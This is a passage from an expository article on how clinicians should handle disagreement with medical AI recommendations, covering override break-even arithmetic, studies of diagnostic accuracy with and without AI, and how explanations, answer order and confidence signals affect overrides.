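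Deference is also harder to defend when the decision is about treatment rather than diagnosis. A system's accuracy at detecting clots can be measured because a scan either shows a clot or doesn't, but there is no correct answer to how much bleeding risk is worth accepting to treat a small one.

### Overruling what the clinician cannot verify

Guidelines mostly favor the clinician. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. Some ethicists add that clinicians should be able to overrule outputs they can't verify.

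Pozzi and colleagues object that these texts grant a power without explaining when to use it. A stricter rule would have the clinician overrule whatever she cannot verify. Dr. Parker can see the clot on the scan, but she can't confirm that a full dose is better than monitoring for this patient, so under this rule she would monitor. She could rarely confirm a treatment recommendation that differed from her own plan, so the system would almost never change a treatment. As Durán and Jongsma argued, a good track record can justify relying on an output that nobody can verify.

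Clinicians who consider only whether to follow or overrule a recommendation can also miss a better option. PE-TER's recommendation might prompt Dr. Parker to reconsider and give a short course of anticoagulant, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues cite a rollercoaster crash as evidence that overruling a computer can cause harm. In 2015, a person overrode a computerized safety system on a ride at Alton Towers in England, and the crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues know of no documented equivalent in medical AI and suspect that few researchers have looked for one.

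### Asking a second clinician

Kempt and Nagel propose that when an AI diagnosis contradicts the physician's, another physician should give a second opinion. A physician can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision with a colleague, but not with an AI.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that an embolism needs prompt treatment, and that a second doctor might propose yet another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The first objection seems weak for a stable patient, because phoning a second doctor takes ten minutes, but it is much stronger at three in the morning, when there may be nobody to call.

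More generally, the rule does nothing when the clinician and the system agree, even if both are wrong. Their agreement may make the clinician more confident in her mistake, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation."

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard rule will work because the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. The clinician and the system may be using different evidence or weighing the same evidence differently. Their assessments of the facts may also match, while the choice depends on what matters to the patient. PE-TER's recommendation and Dr. Parker's could both be cautious, since the first guards against the clot and the second against a bleed.

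Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old man whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and would send him home, while the hospital's system flags a probable cardiac event and recommends admission. This disagreement is about a fact, and tests can help settle it. The patient's preferences can't determine which diagnosis is correct, though in Dr. Parker's case it would make sense to ask the patient which risk worries them more.

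So the approach sorts these two cases well. It is less help to a clinician with five minutes, because she first has to work out why she and the system disagree, and an opaque system gives no reasons. Pozzi and colleagues concede that the more kinds of evidence PE-TER can process, the harder it becomes for Dr. Parker to see which ones counted. A hospital could make the sorting faster by giving staff a list of the system's inputs and something like this table:

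| What the clinician finds | What she can do in a few minutes |
|---|---|
| The system lacks an important fact, such as an earlier bleed | Work out what that fact changes, and depart from the recommendation if it changes enough |
| A quick test could settle the question | Order the test, and meanwhile take the step that is easier to undo |
| The facts are agreed, but each option carries a different risk | Explain both to the patient and ask |
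| She can find no reason for the disagreement | Follow whoever has the better record with patients like this one |

The last row, where a clinician has only a feeling that something is off, is the hard case. It is also where a hospital most needs numbers, because the clinician will sometimes be right.

### When overriding helps on average

Take a tool that is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations. Clinicians override a share *s* of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false override rate). Assume that every catch leads to the right decision, and that following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a right one. Compared with following every recommendation, overriding then helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils:

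e × s > (1 − e) × f

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *e* gives the error rate at which overriding breaks even:

e = f ÷ (s + f)

Suppose clinicians correct 40% of a tool's wrong recommendations and reject 5% of its right ones. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 recommendations they correct 40 of the 100 wrong ones and spoil 45 of the 900 right ones, so patients would be slightly better off if nobody overrode anything. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time, the same clinicians correct 60 decisions and spoil about 43. Overrides correct as many decisions as they spoil when the tool's error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11.1%.

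The intensive care physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. At those rates, their overrides break even when 26% of the tool's recommendations are unsafe. Below that, they would stop more safe doses than unsafe ones.

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate becomes:

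e = f ÷ (k × s + f)

For a tool that recommends insulin doses, following a wrong recommendation could do far more harm than overriding a good one. If *k* is 3 and the 40% and 5% figures stay the same, break-even falls to 4%. For a tool that recommends antibiotics in sepsis, rejecting good advice may do more harm than following bad advice. If it does three times as much, *k* is one-third and break-even rises to 27%.

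As tools improve, clinicians have to become more selective for their overrides to keep helping. With equal harms and a catch rate of 40%, the limits are:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught per 1,000 recommendations | Highest false override rate at which overriding still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |

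If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, clinicians can reject only about one in 250 of its correct recommendations before their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. Even if they caught every error, the limit would be about one in 100.

These are averages over all overrides. A doctor who rejects a dose because the record lists the wrong weight will nearly always be right, however accurate the tool is, but one who rejects it because it seems high may not be. The formula is a reason to eliminate the second kind of override and keep the first.

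### Right advice that clinicians reject

Two studies of image diagnosis report enough detail to compare a tool's actual error rate with the break-even rate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a Korean hospital to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, the same people diagnosed the same images with the AI's answers on screen. They got the main diagnosis right 64% of the time on their own and 90.1% of the time with the AI. The AI alone was right 95% of the time.

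In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 31.7%. Junior trainees did worst after rejecting the AI's answer, with 8 of 48 correct, but even the professors were correct in only 11 of 26.

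Clinicians had some sense of where the AI was weak. The AI must have been wrong in the 33 cases where clinicians rejected its answer and made the correct final diagnosis, so it erred in at least 32% of all rejected cases, compared with 5% of cases overall. But the clinicians' sense of when to reject wasn't good enough, because accepting the AI's answer would still have been right in about two-thirds of the cases they rejected.

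The AI alone got 1,235 readings right, while clinicians using it got 1,171 right, 64 fewer. Since the clinicians corrected at least 33 of the AI's errors, they must have answered wrongly in at least 97 readings that it got right. Some of those 97 may have been slips rather than deliberate overrides, because in 33 readings a clinician who had first agreed with a correct AI answer gave a wrong one three months later.

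Yi and colleagues' test favored the AI in some ways. The same two specialists labeled the training and test images, so the AI had learned to reproduce the judgments it was tested against. The researchers also dropped every image on which the two specialists disagreed, which removed the most debatable cases. Clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image and had no patient to examine.

A study of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the esophagus that can lead to cancer, has a firmer standard of truth because pathologists had examined tissue from every case. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos for cancer or precancerous changes, with and without AI. Of the 1,034 decisions it tabulated, the AI was right in 880. The endoscopists were right in 710 without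 the AI and 770 with it.

The endoscopists reached the right diagnosis in 55 of the 154 cases where the AI was wrong, and the wrong diagnosis in 165 of the 880 cases where it was right. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 11 of those 165 cases. In the rest, they were wrong both with and without the AI. Experts and non-experts each rejected 19% of the AI's correct advice, and experts were no better at catching its errors. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, many endoscopists could say only that it "did not feel right."

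| | Recommendations that were wrong | Wrong ones clinicians corrected | Right ones clinicians rejected | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 5% | At least 51% | At least 8% | 12–13% |
| Roser and colleagues | 15% | 36% | 19% | 34% |

In both studies the AI's error rate was less than half the break-even rate, so the clinicians would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. They still did better with the AI than without it, so a hospital that compared them only with unaided clinicians would have considered the result a success.

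Neither study can separate distrust of AI from a general reluctance to change one's mind. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) did so by varying only the stated source of a test result. In the experiment, 372 Danish primary care physicians read cases of suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result, and estimated it again. Some were told that the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely, and others that it came from an AI tool with the same accuracy. Those who saw the AI result changed their estimates 41% less, and about a third of physicians largely ignored it.

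The physicians also gave too little weight to negative AI results, a mistake they didn't make with the dipstick. The dipstick test for white blood cells detects 81% of infections but correctly rules out infection in only 58% of patients without one, so a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Starting from a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to about 66%, while a negative one lowers it to about 25%. Physicians took this into account with the dipstick, but they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

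Some physicians saw both results and learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They counted the dipstick again anyway.

Huang and colleagues point out that departing from an AI's recommendation isn't necessarily an error, since a physician may know things the AI does not. Such knowledge can't explain their main result, because physicians in both groups had the same information about the patient. Unfamiliarity with the tool might explain it, since the tool was hypothetical and many physicians said they didn't understand how it turned data into a diagnosis.

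### Clinicians and AI as a team

Results like those for ears and Barrett's esophagus are common. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it did better when the people outperformed the AI on their own.

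The formula helps explain this. When people know more than the AI, its error rate is high and many of their overrides are corrections. When the AI knows more, it makes fewer errors, so an override is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A separate 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of clinicians. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. For a hospital that won't let the AI act alone, the improvement over unaided clinicians is the more useful finding.

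The evidence on LLMs is less settled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone, and calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians using AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that their odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

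Writing to families seems to differ from diagnosis. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a study at one hospital of written explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by a physician got one of the top ratings for medical validity, compared with 64.6% of explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% of those by AI alone. A physician can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, which she can't do with a diagnosis that she must either accept or reject.

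Much less is known about treatment decisions like Dr. Parker's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies and found that most of the evidence concerned interpreting diagnostic information.

### The case against human review

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review may soon make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they say AI already outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors lowers performance, so keeping physicians involved will increasingly harm patients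 as AI improves. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

For the first step, they cite, among other studies, one in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 physicians ranked it first in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. They also cite a randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Most of the LLM studies predate models trained to reason through problems at length, so their results probably understate what current systems can do.

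The second step is based on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies. They explain it by people's tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate. They say this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts, and they also expect physicians to lose skill as they rely on AI.

Two of the four have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion without relying on them. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians override it as the endoscopists did, they will spoil about ten decisions for every one they correct.

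#### Whether the cases are alike

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote the physician and author Robert Wachter as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts. He objected that real patients don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

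Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. One described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a "bad headache," which a real patient would be unlikely to do. They prefer Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but made worse decisions than the AI.

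This is better evidence than a written case, but it covers a small part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, in virtual urgent care, and that the physicians who graded the decisions were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Someone still has to treat those patients, which is an argument for splitting the work between AI and physicians, but it doesn't show that a physician should check the AI's recommendations in the other 79%.

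#### What the studies don't measure

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Under a more specific framework quoted by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), physicians are responsible for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

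If researchers had fixed "full-dose anticoagulant" as the right answer, they would have counted Dr. Parker's decision to monitor as an error, even if a well-informed patient preferred it. Some of the good advice that clinicians appear to reject in treatment studies may likewise have conflicted with what patients wanted. But patients' preferences can't explain the ear or Barrett's results, since they don't affect whether there is fluid behind an eardrum. Nor are they a reason for the physician to overrule the system on the facts. Dr. Parker could accept PE-TER's estimate of the risks and still help the patient choose between them.

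In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99% of the physicians surveyed said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

#### Errors that cluster

A clinician's mistakes tend to be particular to her and scattered across her patients. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts them with an AI system's errors, which affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that runs the same model. The hypothetical sepsis tool that was usually wrong about patients on steroids made this kind of error.

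Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Sixty of the errors are among 200 patients with kidney disease, and the other 40 are among the remaining 1,800 patients. Clinicians again catch 40% of errors and reject 5% of correct recommendations.

| | Error rate | Decisions corrected | Decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney disease | 30% | 24 | 7 |
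| Everyone else | 2.2% | 16 | 88 |
| All patients | 5% | 40 | 95 |

Overriding the tool for all patients leaves them worse off, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict. Removing the clinician would lose the 17 extra correct decisions for patients with kidney disease. The best policy here is to let clinicians override the tool freely for those patients and ask them for a specific reason before they override it for anyone else.

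The hospital can adopt that policy only if it has compared the tool's recommendations with outcomes in each patient group and knows which groups it works poorly for. Better still, the developer could fix the model, which would give clinicians less reason to override it for patients with kidney disease too.

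## Presenting recommendations so that errors are noticed

Fixing a model takes time, and in the meantime a hospital can change how the software presents its recommendations. But a change that makes clinicians warier of every recommendation may do more harm than good. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians reject 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The hospital then adds a banner reminding staff that AI makes mistakes. If those rates rise to 50% and 8%, clinicians reject 10 more wrong recommendations but also 27 more correct ones.

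A new way of presenting recommendations is useful if it helps clinicians tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A hospital setting up a tool has to decide how to word the output, what to show beside it, when to show it, and whether to add a warning.

### Recommended actions and predicted outcomes

A system can give a doctor prescriptive advice, such as an instruction to give a patient two liters of fluid, or descriptive information, such as the patient's estimated chances of survival and of fluid in the lungs with two liters and with a smaller amount. Descriptive information leaves the doctor to weigh the risks. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Adam and colleagues in which prescriptive advice biased decisions more than descriptive information did.

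Estimates take longer to read than instructions. They also make overrides harder to count, because the software doesn't recommend an action that the doctor could override.

Clinicians may still follow predictions too readily. Hussain and colleagues showed 32 physicians 12 versions of a case in which a 62-year-old man had newly diagnosed myeloma. The physicians first saw a simulated clinical trial of two unnamed treatments, labeled red and blue, in which patients did better on red, and chose between the two. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for this man and chose again.

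In one version the model predicted no benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. In another it also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 switched. At that point they knew nothing about the model's training or testing. The screen labeled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level," which may have encouraged them to switch.

### Background information about the model

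Hussain and colleagues next told the physicians whether the training data included patients like this one and how the model had performed in outside tests. The night doctor lacked this information. It affected the physicians' confidence more consistently than their choices. In one version, the man was too frail to have qualified for the trial, and the training data included nobody like him. After seeing the predictions, 23 physicians had switched to blue. Only 3 changed their choice when they learned about the gap in the data, although average confidence fell. One physician, however, said the notice gave them more confidence "because it's being honest about it."

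Staying with blue wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the trial didn't cover this man either. Because the case had no right answer, the study can't provide a catch rate or a false override rate. Nearly all the physicians were also still in training.

The notice may have had less effect because it came after the physicians had used the predictions to choose a treatment. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software could make clinicians review such information before it displays a prediction, but they did not test that order.

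The notice should also be short. Some versions included a further check of whether the model could reproduce the trial's results in other patient data. Of the 32 physicians, 20 couldn't correctly describe this check, though they had just used its result to rate the model. A sentence such as "The training data included no patients with kidney disease" is easier to use than a page of test results. Showing it only for patients with kidney disease also avoids giving clinicians a new reason to reject good advice for everyone else.

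### Explanations

An explanation can expose a mistake. If the screen shows that the sepsis score depends mainly on the man's pulse and white cell count, the night doctor can see that the missed beta blocker and the steroid might explain those values. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Two 2023 studies found that explanations changed clinicians' opinions of a system more than their decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians decide how to treat four patients, three of them with recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what most doctors had done. When the screen showed which measurements had most influenced the system's classification of the patient, clinicians rated the advice 0.83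 points more useful on a seven-point scale but did not agree with it more often.

Some clinicians "negotiated" with the system, for example by accepting its advice on one treatment and adjusting or delaying the other. This is awkward on a screen with one accept button for the whole recommendation. Separate buttons for fluid and vasopressor would let a clinician reject only the part that looks wrong, and the log would record a partial override.

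In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians in Vienna to read the records of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival, saw an estimate from what they believed was an AI system, and estimated again. For about half of the patients, the screen also showed the factors supposedly behind the estimate. On the 0-to-1 influence score described earlier, the median was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet physicians who later remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other.

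The researchers had generated the values in the explanations at random, so the explanations couldn't help a physician recognize a bad estimate. The study therefore can't show whether true explanations would help. But it suggests that physicians may trust a system more because of a meaningless explanation, so staff saying they like an explanation feature isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose it.

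#### Skin diagnosis by physicians and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations of an AI's predictions on 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin with and without the AI's prediction, which was right for about 10 of them. Some saw only the prediction and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered most, similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM.

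The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. When the AI was right, the LLM's explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanations and 14.6 with the prediction alone. If those effects hold at other error rates, the explanations would give better overall accuracy than the prediction alone as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. This calculation ignores the difference in harm between a missed melanoma and a false alarm.

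A separate model made each prediction, and the LLM wrote reasons to support it, even when the prediction was wrong. In one case, the LLM described the features of an unusual but noncancerous mole as signs of melanoma.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the LLM's explanations by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the explanations led physicians to reject more correct advice. However, physicians who saw the explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

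Steady accuracy doesn't show that physicians caught the AI's errors if few of them could have made the diagnosis without it. Xu and colleagues found that wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, and they conclude that physicians resist bad advice, but the physicians' accuracy was already low. Suppose 100 physicians see a rash that only 12 of them can identify, and the AI names the wrong disease. If the other 88 all copy the AI's answer, the group's accuracy is still 12%.

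The finding on experience has a similar weakness. The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. More of the students were also "deferential," meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. But a student who ignored the AI and gave a different wrong answer would count as deferential too. The comparison shows that people who know more about skin disease are more often right when the AI is wrong, but it shows less clearly that experience makes them more skeptical. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu plausibly suggests that it might, because an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows.

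#### Three ways to present an LLM's diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both how often clinicians rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, which most of these studies did not do. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. One group worked alone, and three saw GPT-4's diagnosis, each in a different format. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

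| What the radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis was right | Wrong diagnoses they rejected | Right diagnoses they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| A ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 70% | 6–9% |

Step-by-step reasoning from the model raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a plain answer. With the reasoning, radiologists rejected no more wrong diagnoses than with the plain answer, but they rejected fewer correct ones. A list of five possible diagnoses did worse than the reasoning on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

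A hospital shouldn't put too much weight on these differences, because the model also made different mistakes in each format. Among cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained a mistake as when it didn't, so they may not have been checking it closely.

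The model alone still did better than every group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 of the 20 cases. The radiologists kept about 15 of those 16 right answers and rejected nearly three of the four wrong ones. They would have beaten the model if every rejection had led to the right diagnosis, so they must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Noticing errors therefore helps less when clinicians don't know what to do instead.

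Specialists may benefit slightly from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. Overall, the studies give little reason to expect that explanations alone will help clinicians catch many more errors. Explanations that cite checkable facts, such as the pulse and white cell count behind a sepsis score, seem the most promising, because a clinician can compare them with what she knows about the patient.

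### Seeing the advice first or answering first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. If a clinician has to record her own answer before the software shows its recommendation, she has an independent opinion to compare with it. But she may then stick to her own answer even when the recommendation is better.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction first or to answer first. Everyone answered twice, and those who saw the prediction first reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden, so that effort would be similar in both conditions. Physicians' final accuracy was about the same in both. But among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. That gap amounts to roughly four people, because the study split 153 physicians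 among eight groups of about 19.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with a more capable assistant. In the trial, 70 American physicians received up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. After both the physician and the model had assessed a case, the system could list where they agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis.

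| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's answer | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

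Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether physicians catch more errors by answering before or after they see it. The trial mostly tested whether physicians could benefit from good advice. When physicians answered first, seeing the AI's answer raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, which may include errors of commission.

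The two trials suggest that whether clinicians should answer before seeing the recommendation depends on the tool. Answering first may protect against a tool that is often wrong, but it can also make clinicians less likely to accept good advice. The dermatologists described earlier, who answered first, rarely changed their answers even when they were wrong and the AI was right. If a tool rarely errs, requiring clinicians to answer first could do more harm than good.

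Answering first may also take more time. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case when they answered first, though this difference could be due to chance. In the intensive care unit described earlier, with 72 dose recommendations a day, an extra 57 seconds for each would add more than an hour of work a day. Clinicians also can't answer first when a sepsis alert is the first sign that anything is wrong.

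#### A second opinion that copies the first

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to disregard those answers when making its own assessment, but they still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first.

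A model that repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis can give her the false confirmation described earlier. A hospital can avoid this by having the software produce its answer from the patient's record alone and hide it until the physician has entered her own.

### Making the clinician stop and think

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Hussain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who proposed such steps to reduce over-reliance on AI. Software could also delay its recommendation for 30 seconds, show it only on request, or display a question before the clinician can accept it. For the sepsis orders, the question might be, "What else could explain the fast pulse?"

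If a hospital asks clinicians a question before they accept a recommendation, they should catch more errors, though they may also reject more good advice. Putting the question before an override instead should reduce false overrides, but it may also discourage clinicians from correcting real errors.

In the earlier example of a tool that was often wrong about patients with kidney disease, clinicians had to give a reason for overriding it only when treating other patients. The hospital could also ask for a reason before a clinician accepts a recommendation for a patient with kidney disease. Researchers would need to test this arrangement, but clinicians would do the extra work when they are most likely to be making a mistake.

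Hospitals should use these steps sparingly, because a clinician who has to answer the same question 70 times a day will soon answer it without thinking. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI's advice substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. Zewe's article for MIT's news office, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes another approach, in which the clinician gives a hypothesis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

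### Confidence signals and warnings

A warning on every recommendation can't help clinicians decide which ones to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested a more selective warning in 2026, after their first trial found that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice. They asked 72 physicians with training in LLMs to assess six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

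Half of the design was a general reminder, which told physicians in the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. The other half was a signal specific to each recommendation, made up of a numerical rating and a color. According to Qazi and colleagues' trial registration, three LLMs from different companies would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings:

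- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians who got the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who got only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package improved physicians' reasoning in a test where half of the advice was wrong. Because the same physicians got both the reminder and the signals, the trial can't show whether one of them or the combination made the difference.

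The score also doesn't separate errors caught from correct advice rejected, so physicians may have caught more errors while also rejecting some correct advice marked red or orange. Extra caution is likely to help in a test where three of six recommendations are flawed, but it might not help with a tool that rarely errs.

#### When the signal is wrong

Clinicians may reject a correct recommendation because it is marked red, or fail to check a wrong one because it is marked green. Suppose again that a tool makes 100 wrong recommendations and 900 correct ones. Suppose also that clinicians who see red override 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the correct ones, but relax when they don't see red and override only 20% and 3%. The table compares two hypothetical signals with no signal.

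| | Wrong recommendations marked red | Right recommendations marked red | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | 40 | 45 |
| A fairly accurate signal | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 48 | 42 |
| A poor signal | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 36 | 58 |

The fairly accurate signal improves both rates, and the poor one makes both worse. Even the better signal does some harm, because clinicians catch only 6 of the 30 errors it fails to mark, instead of the 12 they would have caught with no signal.

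The signals may be less accurate in practice than in the trial. The researchers deliberately put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other LLMs may spot such errors fairly easily. ChatGPT's own mistakes could be harder to spot, because models trained on similar text may share them. One of the three models rating the recommendations was also GPT-5.1, the model being checked.

The color boundaries can also mislead, because nearly identical ratings can get different colors. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests were 90%, a recommendation with an average rating of 89% would be red and one with 91% would be orange. Showing the number beside the color, as the trial did, lets physicians see how small the difference is.

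A hospital can test a signal before staff see it. The software can assign colors for a month without showing them, while experts who don't know the colors review a sample of recommendations of each color. If red recommendations are wrong no more often than green ones, the hospital should leave the signal off. If they are wrong much more often, it can show the signal to some clinicians and not others, then compare how often each group catches wrong recommendations and how often it overrides correct ones.

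## Checking whether staff are free to override

A clinician who recognizes that a recommendation is wrong may still accept it, however the hospital presents the tool's output. She may need permission to decline it, have other patients waiting, or fear a lawsuit if she overrides it and is mistaken. The hospital can't tell this from the log, which records the same acceptance whether she noticed the error or missed it.

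An assessor can tell the two apart by adding a question to the in-house test described earlier. After each case, staff say whether they think the recommendation is right, and then what they would do with it on their own ward at night. Suppose they see 100 wrong recommendations, judge 60 wrong, and would decline only 35. Clearer screens might help with the 40 they didn't recognize, but not with the 25 they judged wrong and still wouldn't decline. The test should include right recommendations too, because a rule that keeps staff from declining bad advice also keeps them from declining good advice.

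### Hospital rules

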